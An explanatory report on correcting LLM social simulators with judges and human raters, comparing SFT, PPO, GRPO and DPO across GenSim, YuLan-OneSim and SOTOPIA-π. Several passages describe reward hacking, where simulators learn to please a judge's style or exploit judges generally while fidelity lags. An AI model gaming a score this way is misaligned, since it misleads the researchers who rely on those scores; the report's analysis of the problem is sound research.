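# Correcting simulated human behaviour with LLM judges and human feedback

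## How simulated people are corrected

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write in the voice of almost anyone. Since the early 2020s, researchers have used them to play people: survey respondents, shoppers, patients, students, forum users. In this report, a *simulator* is an LLM that speaks or acts as a person would. It may play one person in one conversation, or every inhabitant of an artificial town. Studies with real participants are slow and expensive, and nobody would permit some experiments that would interest social scientists, such as changing a whole region's hiring rules to see what happens. Simulators make such studies cheap, but how informative the results are depends on how closely the simulated people behave like real ones.

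When a simulated person behaves oddly, researchers can correct it. They obtain an assessment of the action or a better version of it, then use further training to make the better behaviour more likely. The assessment can come from a *human rater*, a person paid or asked to give it, or from a *judge*, a second LLM instructed to assess the first one's output. Judges are fast and cost very little, but they have biases, such as rating text more highly when it resembles their own. Human raters are closer to the people being simulated, but they are slow, expensive and sometimes wrong.

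### A job seeker and a vacancy

In a hypothetical labour market simulation, one agent is a 41-year-old woman who lost her job as a warehouse supervisor four months ago. She has no driving licence, and her last two applications were unsuccessful. The simulation shows her a vacancy for a logistics coordinator, which involves night shifts at a depot thirty kilometres away and requires a driving licence. The simulator receives a prompt, q, containing her profile, her memories, the advertisement and an instruction to decide what she does next. The text it returns is her action, a. In this example, she applies at once, doesn't mention the licence, and writes that she is passionate about the company's vision for sustainable logistics.

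In a questionnaire the harm would end with that one poor answer, but a simulation that runs for many rounds carries it forward. The application enters her memory and so becomes part of her next prompt. A simulated employer also has to respond to it, and if the employer hires her, another agent who would have taken the job stays unemployed. Even if errors did not spread this way, and each action independently had a 2% chance of being bad, the chance that a given agent had at least one bad action in her history after 50 rounds would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

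The worse problem is that one agent's inconsistency can change how the others act. Simulations of this kind exist largely to show patterns that emerge from many individual decisions, and *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) warns that researchers may mistake a pattern produced by such inconsistency for a real social phenomenon. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, describe a related risk called *simulation drift*. Agents in a simulated debate start each round with the opinions they held at the end of the last. Once those opinions have moved away from anything a human population would hold, the simulator's accuracy from that starting point is unknown, and each further round can increase the drift. Researchers could look for this more often. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026),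 most work treats a model's output as the result of a single trial and assumes that quality stays constant from turn to turn.

So there is reason to correct the action a early. *Scoring* gives it a number s, say 2 on a scale from 1 (absurd) to 5 (entirely reasonable). *Revising* replaces it with a better action, a′. Here, a′ might be that she gets as far as the licence requirement, closes the advertisement and searches for day shifts on a bus route. An LLM judge or a human rater can do either, which makes four kinds of feedback. *GenSim* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) presents all four as options within a single simulation platform.

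A score is quick to give but carries little information. The 2 does not show whether the problem was the decision to apply, the silence about the licence or the prose. A revision does show this, but it requires a stronger claim. A rater can give a 2 simply because they believe people like this woman seldom act this way, but to write a′ they need a view on what she would have done instead, which is still one person's guess about another.

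### Plausible is not the same as faithful

An action's *plausibility* is how believable it looks, and its *fidelity* is how closely it matches what real people do. The two can differ because real people do implausible things, such as applying for jobs they cannot do, misreading advertisements and sending the same letter to forty employers. The revision above looks more sensible than the original action but may well be less faithful. A real woman in this position might have applied without the licence because her benefits depended on proof of applications. If so, correcting the simulator towards plausibility would have made it less faithful to real behaviour.

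Measuring fidelity for one person requires a *reference reply*, a record of what the real person said or did in the simulated situation, which an invented job seeker does not have. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, note that researchers typically lack such ground truth and that many rely on believability instead. Of the 35 studies they reviewed, 15 used only subjective assessments. They object most strongly to using LLMs to assess plausibility, which they consider circular. This is a good objection because a judge and a simulator learn from much the same text. If that text gives both the same mistaken picture of how unemployed people behave, the judge will approve exactly the actions that most need correcting. Human raters can also have a mistaken picture, but they did not get it from the same training.

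Fidelity can mean matching individuals or matching the distribution of behaviour across a population, and a simulator can do one without the other. Suppose that 60% of real job seekers with this woman's profile would apply for the vacancy and 40% would not, and that nothing in the profile shows which. A simulator that makes all of them apply gets 60% of individuals right, and no other strategy does better. But it also produces a labour market in which nobody with this profile ever passes over a vacancy. A simulator that makes each agent apply with probability 0.6 gets the population right but matches only 52% of individuals (0.6² + 0.4²). The first simulator is better for predicting what one client will do, and the second is better for studying labour markets.

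Averages can hide individual failure in another way. If the simulator makes one person a point too keen on a five-point scale and another a point too reluctant, the errors cancel and the average is still correct. Pohl and colleagues, who built a simulated counterpart for each of 391 real participants, therefore report both the mean difference between participants and their counterparts, which shows whether the simulator leans in one direction, and the mean absolute error, which ignores the sign and shows how far off the simulator is for a typical person.

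A simulation can match the distribution of human behaviour and still get wrong how people react to events, and over many rounds those reactions drive everything else. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares simulated and human players of a repeated cooperation game on three measures: the overall level of cooperation, the spread between cooperative and uncooperative individuals, and how players respond to what their neighbours just did. In the labour market, these would correspond to the number of applications in each round, the spread between people who apply for everything and people who apply for almost nothing, and the effect of a rejection on the next application. A score for a single action does not, on its own, directly measure any of these.

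### What training does with a score or a revision

An LLM writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an action gives π(a | q), the probability that the simulator responds to prompt q with action a. Every method below works by changing π. The symbol π₀ denotes the model before correction.

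**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** is the natural use for a revision. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss

loss(SFT) = −log π(a′ | q)

which is small when the model gives a′ a high probability. (In practice an average over the tokens of a′ is common.) SFT uses every word of the revision. It ignores the original action, and with it the information that a was a mistake and how bad a mistake it was. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a model for mathematics that also puts several training methods into one notation, shows this compactly: in SFT each example has a weight of exactly 1. A revision that rescued a ridiculous action counts for as much as one that changed a phrase. Over many examples, moreover, SFT pulls the simulator towards the habits of whoever wrote the revisions. If a judge wrote them, the simulated job seekers come to resemble the judge's idea of job seekers. Put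 reference replies in place of a′, and the same formula pulls towards real people.

A score offers no text to imitate, so it needs **reinforcement learning (RL)**, in which the model produces actions of its own and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The score then goes by the name of *reward*. The usual aim is to maximise

average of s(q, a) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where the average runs over prompts and over actions that the current model produces. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model has moved from the original: it is the average of log π(a | q) − log π₀(a | q) over the trained model's own actions, and it is zero when the two models agree. The number β sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the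 scores are accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

For simulated people the second reason matters a great deal, and the penalty meets it only in part. The model that maximises this objective has a known form:

π*(a | q) is proportional to π₀(a | q) · exp(s(q, a) / β)

In the earlier example, 60% of job seekers would apply, and the simulator may already have this right. If a judge finds both choices believable but gives 5 to applying and 4 to passing the vacancy over, the formula raises the share who apply to 80% with β = 1 and to 92% with β = 0.5. The judge has made no error, since applying may really be a little easier to believe. But the judge scores single actions, so optimising its score distorts a distribution that was already correct.

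*Reward hacking* means raising a score without improving what the score was meant to measure. For example, if a judge gives higher marks to actions that come with careful reasons, the simulator can raise its plausibility score by making every job seeker weigh commuting times and career goals in three tidy paragraphs before deciding anything. This makes the agents less like people who read job advertisements on a phone. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) discusses this problem as over-optimisation and connects it with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target. He distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. A simulator that has hacked its reward still scores well on new prompts, so testing it on them with the same judge will not expose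 the fault, but an independent measure, such as a comparison with reference replies, can.

**PPO** (proximal policy optimisation) is one way to pursue the objective. Alongside the simulator it trains a second network, the value model, which predicts the reward to expect. The *advantage* A of an action is, roughly, the reward it received minus that prediction. If A is positive, training makes the action more probable, and if negative, less. PPO also limits how far a single batch of feedback can push the model. Let ρ be the action's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that produced it. PPO then maximises

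min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where "clip" holds ρ within the stated range. With ε = 0.2, an action with a positive advantage gains nothing further once it has become 20% more probable. (The calculation runs token by token in practice.) PPO uses the size of the score: a 5 where the value model expected a 3 has more effect than a 4. It has no access to the reasons. A single number normally arrives at the end of the action, and the value model has to estimate how much each earlier token had to do with it, which *DeepSeekMath* names as a difficulty of the method.

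**GRPO** (group relative policy optimisation), which that paper introduced, does without the value model. It has the simulator produce a group of G actions for the same prompt, collects a reward for each, and compares them with one another:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r₁…r_G) / (standard deviation of r₁…r_G)

Suppose the simulator writes four actions for the job seeker, and the judge scores them 2, 3, 3 and 4. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation 0.71, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Training makes the last action more probable and the first less, and takes no lesson from the two in the middle. (With the other common formula for the standard deviation, which divides by G − 1, the outer values would be ±1.22; *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention, with group size and the diversity of rewards, among the things on which the estimate depends.)

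GRPO ignores the absolute level of the scores. If the four scores are instead 1, 1, 1 and 2, the advantages are −0.58 three times and +1.73. The action that scored 2 is still bad, but it gets a stronger push than the 4 got in the better group, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences within a group. Lambert describes this bias and a variant that omits the division, under which the 4 would get +1 and the 2 only +0.75. If all four scores are equal, every advantage is zero (a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero) and the simulator learns nothing from them. This is a practical worry with a five-point scale, since a judge that gives a 4 to nearly everything will produce many such groups. In its usual form, GRPO also gives every token in an action the same advantage, so a sensible decision is penalised along with the silly covering letter attached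 to it.

**DPO** (direct preference optimisation) learns from pairs, and a revision supplies one ready-made: a′ is better than a. The loss is

loss(DPO) = −log σ( β log [π(a′ | q) / π₀(a′ | q)] − β log [π(a | q) / π₀(a | q)] )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Each bracket shows how much more probable an action has become since training began. The loss falls as a′ gains on a. Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the same penalised objective as above, on the assumption that the chance of preferring one output to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. The penalty is thus built in, and no separate model of the reward is necessary. DPO also gives most weight to the pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round.

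Unlike SFT, DPO uses the mistake as well as the correction. But it ignores how much better the correction is, so it treats an absurd action with an excellent revision the same as a decent action with a slight improvement. Because the loss depends only on the gap between a′ and a, it can fall while a′ becomes less probable, as long as the probability of a falls by a larger factor. In the standard recipe, the model being trained writes both actions in the pair, whereas here a judge or a human rater wrote a′. The easiest difference to learn may therefore be one of style, such as a judge's fondness for certain phrases, rather than the decision about the vacancy. When the preferred texts come from elsewhere, Rafailov and colleagues recommend fine-tuning on them first and using the result as π₀, which reduces the mismatch between π₀ and the source of those texts.

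### Money, time, expertise and computing

The training method determines when feedback is needed. SFT and DPO can use feedback collected in advance. PPO and GRPO need a score for each new action the simulator produces during training, and human raters can't keep up with that. The usual solution is to collect human ratings first, train a *reward model* to predict them, and use its predictions as the scores. So "RL from human feedback" generally means RL from a model's estimate of human feedback, and the simulator can exploit the errors in that estimate just as it can exploit a judge's.

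Human feedback costs far more than feedback from an LLM. Lambert puts the 2026 price of a single piece of human preference data at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and the price of the same data from an LLM at less than a cent. Larooij and Törnberg describe a modest simulation in which 100 agents each have 10 interactions at each of 100 steps, which takes 100,000 LLM calls. At 100 tokens in and 100 out per call, and the lowest OpenAI prices of June 2025, one run costs about $5, though prompts that include a profile and a memory would be much longer. At Lambert's prices, scoring every action would cost far more than the run itself, up to $1,000 with an LLM judge and at least $100,000 with human raters, so in practice human raters can see only a sample.

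Human and AI feedback differ in their errors as well as their cost. By Lambert's rule of thumb, human data has high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has low noise and high bias. Collecting more ratings reduces the effect of noise, but it doesn't reduce a bias shared by all of a judge's scores.

Human scoring is also slow. At half a minute per action, 100,000 scores would take more than 830 hours, and writing revisions would take even longer. If the corrections are applied between rounds, the simulation has to wait for them.

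The cost of expertise is harder to estimate. Larooij and Törnberg found both crowd-workers and domain experts serving as raters, and the experts were often the researchers themselves. A crowd-worker can spot a covering letter that no one would send, but knowing how people behave after four months without work takes an employment adviser or someone who has been through it, and a simulated psychiatric patient needs a clinician. Such people cost more per hour, and there are fewer of them.

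The amount of computing needed depends mainly on how much text the model generates during training. SFT and DPO require no generation. PPO generates text throughout, and also keeps in memory a value model about as large as the simulator. GRPO removes the value model and uses the freed memory to draw more samples per prompt. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 outputs for each question. At that rate, one pass through a thousand job-seeker prompts would need 64,000 scores, which an LLM judge could supply at little cost but most panels of human raters could not.

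## GenSim and YuLan-OneSim: scoring or revising each action

GenSim, the platform that offers all four kinds of feedback, can run simulations with up to 100,000 agents. Tang and colleagues released it in October 2024 with three ready-made scenarios: a job market, a recommender system and a group discussion. They argued for using so many agents partly because small samples give unstable results. They asked an LLM to predict how users of a film website would rate particular films, ran this ten times at each of four sample sizes, and found that the predicted ratings varied much less between runs when the sample was larger. But a larger sample reduces only random variation. If every agent runs on the same model, and that model misrepresents how people look for work, the error will remain even with 100,000 agents. GenSim has a separate mechanism for correcting errors of that kind.

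### The job market experiment

A GenSim user runs a simulation for several rounds, pauses it, labels some of the actions, fine-tunes the model behind the agents, and continues with the updated model. The user can label actions through the platform's interface or have OpenAI's GPT-4o do it. Each label is either a score or a revision. GenSim uses scored actions, (q, a, s), for proximal policy optimization (PPO) and revised actions, (q, a′), for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). An action can have one or both kinds of label.

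Tang and colleagues tested this in a simulated job market, with agents running on Meta's Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o giving the feedback. They first labelled different numbers of actions from a single round, fine-tuned the model, and had GPT-4o rate how reasonable the new actions were on a scale from 1 to 5. Both methods improved the ratings at every number of labels, and SFT did better than PPO. They then ran several rounds, each time using the model fine-tuned on the round before. The ratings were poor without correction and much better with either method, and the improvement grew over the rounds. The paper shows these results in charts and doesn't give the numbers in the text, so the direction of the effects is clearer than their size.

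Tang and colleagues think SFT did better because a revised action may contain "more effective and comprehensive information" than a score. This is reasonable, but it also means that comparing equal numbers of labels favours SFT, since a revision may run to a hundred words and a score is one digit. The difference in effort hardly matters when GPT-4o does the labelling, but it would matter with human raters. If someone can score six actions in the time it takes to rewrite one, then 100 revisions should be compared with 600 scores, and the experiment does not show which would work better.

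SFT's lead may also arise partly because GPT-4o both writes the training revisions and judges the results, though the experiment didn't test this. SFT on those revisions teaches Llama to write like GPT-4o. A simulator trained with PPO starts from its own wording and receives only a number, so it should pick up less of GPT-4o's style. Some of the gap between the methods could therefore come from GPT-4o giving higher scores to text that resembles its own, and the ratings alone can't show how much.

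The growing improvement over several rounds also has more than one possible explanation. Sensible decisions in the first round may give the second a better history to start from. That would be the best news for social simulation, because it would mean that early correction stops errors from spreading. But the model also receives more training each round, which gives it another opportunity to adapt to the kinds of decisions GPT-4o rates highly. One could separate these effects by giving the *uncorrected* model the histories that the corrected model produced. If its ratings rose too, better histories would explain part of the gain.

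### Verifier, reasoner, refiner and tuner

GenSim's successor, *YuLan-OneSim* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), came from an overlapping group at Renmin University of China. It is a simulator for researchers who don't program. The user describes a scenario in ordinary language, and LLMs write the code. It includes 50 default scenarios, one of them a labour market. Its feedback loop divides the work among four roles.

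1. The *verifier* checks an action against predefined metrics and gives it a score, s.
2. The *reasoner* writes an explanation of the score.
3. If s is below a threshold, θ, the *refiner* writes a better action, a′, using the prompt, the original action, the score and the explanation.
4. The *tuner* fine-tunes the simulator on the examples collected in this way.

For every action that scores below the threshold, the system keeps the quadruplet (q, a, s, a′). SFT uses only q and a′, while reinforcement learning can use all four. Either an LLM or a person can fill each role (verifier, reasoner or refiner), so an expert could score the actions while a model rewrites them.

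Unlike GenSim, YuLan-OneSim gives a poor action both a score and a revision, which produces the pairs that DPO needs. The quadruplet does not include the explanation, so the explanation can affect the simulator only through how the refiner uses it. A method called DITTO trains on written criticism more directly.

The threshold determines which behaviour the simulator can unlearn, and this can cause problems even when the verifier is fairly sensible. Suppose that 15% of real job seekers apply for posts whose formal requirements they do not meet, and that the simulator already reproduces this share. Suppose also that the verifier scores these applications 2 and all other actions at least 3. With θ = 3, the loop revises every unqualified application and leaves the other 85% of actions alone. Nothing offsets these revisions, because nobody flags a sensible action for being too common in the population.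 If the simulator learned fully from these revisions, the share of unqualified applications would fall from the correct 15% to zero.

A check against real records would reveal the mistake, but Wang, Gao and colleagues designed the loop partly for fields where privacy, ethics and limited access often rule out using such records. In their alternative, which they call a "social science gym", users pass on their understanding of society by scoring and revising what the agents do. This is an advantage of human feedback, since an experienced employment adviser may know things that no available dataset contains.

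A sociologist who expects generous unemployment benefits to make people search less for work may score agents as more realistic when they behave this way. After fine-tuning on those scores, the simulation will show the same effect. The *Technical Architecture* page of YuLan-OneSim's documentation gives the loop's goal as alignment with "expected behavioral patterns". If those expectations come from the theory being tested, the simulation's agreement with them is not evidence for the theory.

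### One job offer in the loop

YuLan-OneSim's job market example gives each job seeker attributes such as skills, experience, attitude to risk and a *reservation wage*, the lowest pay at which the person would take a job. An invented agent might be a cautious 34-year-old payroll clerk who has been out of work for nine weeks. His reservation wage is €2,400 a month, and he has an interview with another firm next Tuesday. An employer offers him €2,050 and wants an answer by Friday. The prompt, q, contains all of this. The simulator returns an action, a, in which he accepts immediately and thanks the employer for an incredible opportunity to grow.

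An LLM verifier scores the applicant's acceptance 2 out of 5. The reasoner outputs three reasons for the score: the offer is €350 below his minimum, he has another interview within days, and he did not try to negotiate. Because the score is below the threshold of 3, the refiner writes a revised action, a′, in which he asks whether the firm could go up to €2,400 and whether he could reply on Wednesday instead. The system stores the prompt, the acceptance, the score and the counter-offer.

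If the tuner uses SFT, it makes the counter-offer more probable after this prompt and may do the same after similar ones. If it uses DPO, it makes the counter-offer more probable *relative to* the immediate acceptance. When DPO training begins, the model is identical to its reference version, so both log ratios in the loss are zero and the loss for this pair is −log σ(0), or about 0.69. The loss would be the same if the verifier had given the acceptance a 1, because in this form of DPO the score only determines whether an action gets a revision and isn't used in the loss.

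Suppose the verifier is instead an employment adviser who has watched many clients lower their minimum once their savings began to run out. She gives the acceptance a 4, which is above the threshold, so the action isn't sent to the refiner and the tuner gets nothing to train on. The two verifiers disagree about whether the action is an error or ordinary behaviour, and neither can check what the payroll clerk would really have done, because he is simulated.

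Records of real people in similar positions would help, though they may not give a single correct answer. If 30% of those people accepted such offers, the loop would have to leave about 30% of the acceptances in place to preserve that share, and a refiner that judges each case separately would not necessarily do so.

### A different ranking of methods in 2026

The experiments in the 2025 paper covered the quality of the generated code, the simulator's speed, its agreement with a social theory and with Brazilian housing data, and an automated research assistant. They didn't test whether the feedback loop improved anything. *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) included that test. It introduced S-Researcher, a system built on top of YuLan-OneSim that designs social science experiments, runs them with simulated people and writes up the results.

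Wang, Li and colleagues tested the feedback on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, both much smaller than GenSim's models. They trained each model for four successive rounds on the loop's feedback, using either SFT or DPO, and an LLM judge assessed reliability after every round. SFT produced steady gains of 3.0% to 3.7%. DPO improved Qwen by 27.4% and Llama by 19.8%, with most of the gain coming in the first two or three rounds before it levelled off.

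To get a sense of these sizes, imagine a simulator that began with an average of 3 on a five-point scale. A gain of 3.7% would take it to 3.1, which a reader of the transcripts might not notice, and a gain of 27.4% would take it to 3.8. (The starting score is invented, and the paper does not describe the judge's scale.)

SFT did better than PPO in GenSim but much worse than DPO in the 2026 test. One possible explanation, which neither paper tested, is that methods do better when they use more of the feedback. In GenSim, PPO used the action and a score, while SFT used a revision. DPO used both the revision and the action it was meant to replace, so it could learn what to avoid as well as what to write. If this explanation is right, DPO would beat SFT and SFT would beat PPO in both settings.

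GenSim may also have used PPO in an unusual way. PPO normally scores new actions as the model changes, but Tang and colleagues describe it as learning from actions already labelled. If it had no other scores, training could make those actions more or less common but had little chance of finding better ones. For example, if all the labelled replies to a low job offer were poor, PPO could at best have favoured the least poor of them.

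DPO may instead just be better at learning what the judge rates highly. It can train the simulator to copy the style of the LLM that writes the revisions as well as its decisions. If the LLM that measures the outcome favours a similar style, its ratings will rise sharply whether or not the agents have become more like people. SFT also teaches the revising LLM's habits, but it doesn't explicitly train the simulator away from its old ones.

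Differences between the experiments could also explain part of the result. A model with one billion parameters may respond to training differently from one with eight billion, and a learning rate that suits DPO may be too low for SFT. Settling this would require applying all three methods to the same model with the same labelled actions, then evaluating the results with the same independent test.

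GenSim's improvements were still growing when its experiment ended, whereas those in the 2026 test levelled off. The threshold may have contributed to the plateau, though the paper does not test this. If 40 of every 100 actions fall below θ in the first round and each round of training halves that number, the next three rounds supply only 20, 10 and 5 new examples to learn from. A small model might equally have reached the limit of what it could do. In either case, the plateau would not mean that the simulated people matched human behaviour.

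### When a judge trains the simulator and also tests it

GPT-4o supplied GenSim's feedback and then measured the improvement. In the 2026 test, LLMs again did both jobs. Wang, Li and colleagues don't name the judge that measured their gains, so it may or may not have been the same model as the verifier. The trouble with this arrangement is easiest to see if one writes the judge's score for an action as the sum of two parts,

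j(a) = f(a) + b(a)

where f is the score the action would deserve for its fidelity and b is the judge's bias, both in points on the scale. Training changes the average of each, so the measured gain is

Δj = Δf + Δb

Suppose the average score rises from 2.8 to 3.6. The whole 0.8 could be a gain in fidelity. It could also combine a 0.2 gain in fidelity with a 0.6 increase in bias, or a 0.1 loss in fidelity with a 0.9 increase in bias. The judge's scores are the same in all three cases. Even if the bias b was small before training, it can grow, because the training signal mixes fidelity with bias and the simulator learns to produce more of whatever the judge overrates. Judge and human scores did diverge under training in SOTOPIA-π, which trained conversational agents on GPT-4's ratings.

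A simple precaution is to score the same outputs again with a different judge. Two 2026 papers on training models for tasks other than simulating people did this. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026), on instruction following, replaced GPT-5-mini with DeepSeek-V4-Pro for the final evaluation, and its method still had the highest average, 55.07 against 54.24 for the nearest rival. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), on open-ended writing, rescored the same responses with GPT-4.1 in place of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and its method kept its lead on all four benchmarks.

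For GenSim, this would have meant sending the saved job-market actions to a model from another company. If SFT's lead over PPO had shrunk, GPT-4o's bias toward its own style would have become a more likely explanation. If the lead had held, that explanation would have become less likely but still possible, because two judges trained on similar text can share a bias. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that some models learned to write outputs that exploited the judge, and that the same strategies also earned high scores on widely used benchmarks. Changing the judge therefore does not necessarily expose a simulator that has learned to exploit judges in general.

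Both platforms allow human feedback, but neither experiment compared it with the LLM's. Tang and colleagues acknowledged this gap in a limitations section they added to GenSim for its conference publication in April 2025. They write that the "prohibitive cost of human annotation" prevented them from checking systematically whether the judge's scores agreed with those of human experts, a limitation that applies to the evaluation as well as the feedback. They are especially concerned about culturally sensitive scenarios, and add that the biases in how LLMs identify and correct errors remain unexamined.

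A systematic check across many cultures would be expensive, but a limited one need not be. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), which also used LLM judges for both the reward and the final scores, included a small check. Its three authors rated 150 responses themselves, without knowing which model had written each one, how far its training had progressed, or what score the judge had given it. They then compared each rater with the average of the other two, and did the same for the judge. On Krippendorff's α, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the judge reached 0.786 and the human raters 0.807. The judge ranked the responses about as well as a person did, but it tended to rate some of them as less harmful than people did. The authors therefore trust it to track changes during training but not to give absolute levels.

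Having three people each rate 150 actions would produce 450 ratings. At half a minute each, the ratings would take under four hours in total, and at Lambert's price of one to ten dollars or more per human judgement, they would cost from $450 to $4,500 or more. For GenSim, the sample would have to include actions from before and after training, because a judge that agrees with people on the original simulator's output may not agree with them once the simulator has adapted to the judge. Even then, the raters would be assessing plausibility, so good agreement would make the judge a trustworthy substitute for them but would not establish that real job seekers behave like the agents.

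The 2026 paper includes an experiment with 120 human participants, but the experiment does not test the feedback loop. S-Researcher had used simulated people to study a *public goods game*, in which four players each receive 10 tokens and decide how many to put into a shared pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6, and everyone benefits from it. One player leads by contributing 2, 5 or 8 tokens, and the others know whether the leader chose the amount or had to give it, which makes six conditions. In the simulation, followers gave more when the leader gave more, and for any given leader contribution, they gave more if the leader had no choice.

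Wang, Li and colleagues then had the 120 people play the same game. The human followers showed both patterns, and the correlation between simulated and human contributions across the six conditions was 0.915. This is good evidence for the finding about leaders, and better than any judge could supply, but it is weaker evidence that the agents behave like people in other respects. A correlation between six averages does not measure how much individuals differ from one another, and the agents' responses were 20 to 300 times less variable than those of humans. It also does not measure the size of an effect. The leader's contribution had a standardised effect of 0.794 on the agents and 0.491 on the people, while whether the leader had a choice had an effect of 0.104 on the agents and 0.251 on the people.

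The participants did not score or revise any simulated actions, and the paper does not compare a simulator's performance in the game before and after fine-tuning. That comparison would have been simple to add because the human contributions had already been collected. Running the game with both the original and the fine-tuned model would have shown whether the loop brought the agents closer to those 120 people.

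## SOTOPIA-π: training on GPT-4's ratings

*SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned a small model on conversations that GPT-4 had rated highly. Both GPT-4 and people rated the model before and after training. In GPT-4's ratings, the trained model came close to GPT-4 itself at achieving its characters' goals. Human raters also saw an improvement, but a smaller one.

### Two characters with private goals

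The conversations take place in a text environment from *SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), which has 90 scenarios and 40 invented characters. In one scenario, a man is asking $100 for an antique chair. He wants to get $90, the buyer wants to pay $80, and neither knows the other's goal. Friends and relatives can see each other's profiles except for secrets, while strangers can't see each other's profiles at all. On each turn, a character can speak, gesture, act, do nothing or leave, and a conversation lasts at most 20 turns.

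Afterwards, a judge or a human rater scores each character on seven dimensions. Before anyone trained on these scores, Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4's ratings with those of Amazon Mechanical Turk workers on about 200 conversations, with two workers rating each. Of 235 candidate raters, 43 passed the qualification task. The correlations below are for characters played by models.

| Dimension | What it measures | Range | Correlation of GPT-4 with people |
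|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | How far the character achieved its goal | 0 to 10 | 0.71 |
| Financial and material benefits | Gains and losses | −5 to 5 | 0.62 |
| Relationship | Whether the relationship improved or suffered | −5 to 5 | 0.56 |
| Believability | Natural behaviour that fits the profile | 0 to 10 | 0.45 |
| Knowledge | New and important information gained | 0 to 10 | 0.33 |
| Social rules | Breaches of norms or laws | −10 to 0 | 0.33 |
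| Secret | Secrets given away | −10 to 0 | 0.22 |

Wang, Yu and colleagues chose goal completion as their training signal because it was where GPT-4's ratings agreed best with human ratings. GPT-4's scores account for about half of the variation in human scores for goal completion. For believability, arguably the more natural choice for a simulator, the correlation is 0.45, so GPT-4's scores account for only about a fifth of the variation (0.45²).

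A judge's scores can correlate highly with human ratings and still be too generous, since adding one point to every score would leave the correlation unchanged. Zhou and colleagues found that when GPT-4's rating differed from the average human rating, it was more often higher than lower.

### Choosing conversations by their score

For each round of training, GPT-4 wrote 100 new social tasks, none of which appeared in the later tests. Ten pairs of characters played each task, producing 1,000 conversations. GPT-4 scored how well each character achieved its goal, and the better conversations became SFT examples for the open model Mistral-7B.

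Wang, Yu and colleagues obtained the conversations in two ways. In *behaviour cloning*, GPT-4 played both characters, and Mistral learned to reproduce what they said and did. The filter kept the two best-scoring conversations per task for each character, along with others whose scores passed a threshold based on the averages. In *self-reinforcement*, Mistral played both characters and learned from the top 20% of its own conversations on each task. Ranking within a task keeps hard tasks in the training data. In preliminary experiments, a fixed cut-off had worked badly on tasks that varied in difficulty.

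SOTOPIA-π uses scores differently from both reinforcement learning and YuLan-OneSim, where a score threshold triggers a revision. SOTOPIA-π uses the score only to decide whether a conversation enters the training set. SFT then trains the model to imitate the conversation's clumsy turns along with its good ones.

The strongest version of the model went through behaviour cloning and then self-reinforcement. GPT-4 wrote the training tasks, supplied the conversations the model first imitated, selected the training examples and scored the final test.

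### What GPT-4 and the human raters found

For the test, each model played 14 hard scenarios with GPT-3.5 as its partner. GPT-4 and human raters scored goal completion in the same 28 conversations per model, two from each scenario.

| Model | GPT-4's score | Human score | Difference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Self-reinforcement only | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
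| Behaviour cloning only | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 | 0.73 |
| Behaviour cloning, then self-reinforcement | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 | 0.86 |

The fully trained model trails GPT-4 by 0.18 points on the judge's scores and by 0.96 on the human scores. It gained 2.46 points over the untrained model on the judge's scores and 1.40 on the human scores. If we use the human score as f in the earlier formula, Δj = Δf + Δb, the judge's bias grew by 1.06 points. Training on the judge's ratings did improve the model by the human measure, but the judge's scores overstated the gain by about three quarters. In more severe cases of reward hacking, the simulator gets worse while its score rises.

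Most of the extra bias came with behaviour cloning, which raised the difference from 0.36 to 1.27. A preference for GPT-4's style could explain part of this but not all of it, because GPT-4's own conversations show a difference of only 0.64. Perhaps Mistral learned to imitate the sound of GPT-4's successful conversations more readily than it learned to succeed. A character who thanks the seller warmly and sums up a deal may earn a high score from the judge even if the deal is poor. SOTOPIA-π did not test this explanation.

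The correlation also fell, from 0.76 to 0.58. Self-reinforcement only needs the judge to rank conversations correctly, and a judge that was merely too generous would still do that. If the ranking has also become worse, another round of training will select its examples less well. But 28 conversations are too few to be sure that it has, because a 95% interval around 0.58 runs from about 0.26 to 0.78, which includes the untrained model's 0.76.

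The goal scores are uncertain for the same reason. The p-value for the trained model's human-rated gain over the untrained model is 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the p-value for its deficit against GPT-4 is 0.213. GPT-4 also scored a larger set of 140 conversations per model from the same scenarios. On that set, the trained model trailed GPT-4 by 0.58, compared with 0.18 on the 28 conversations, and its gain from training was 1.50 instead of 2.46. The smaller set evidently made the trained model look better. People rated only those 28 conversations, so their scores for it might also have been lower on the larger set.

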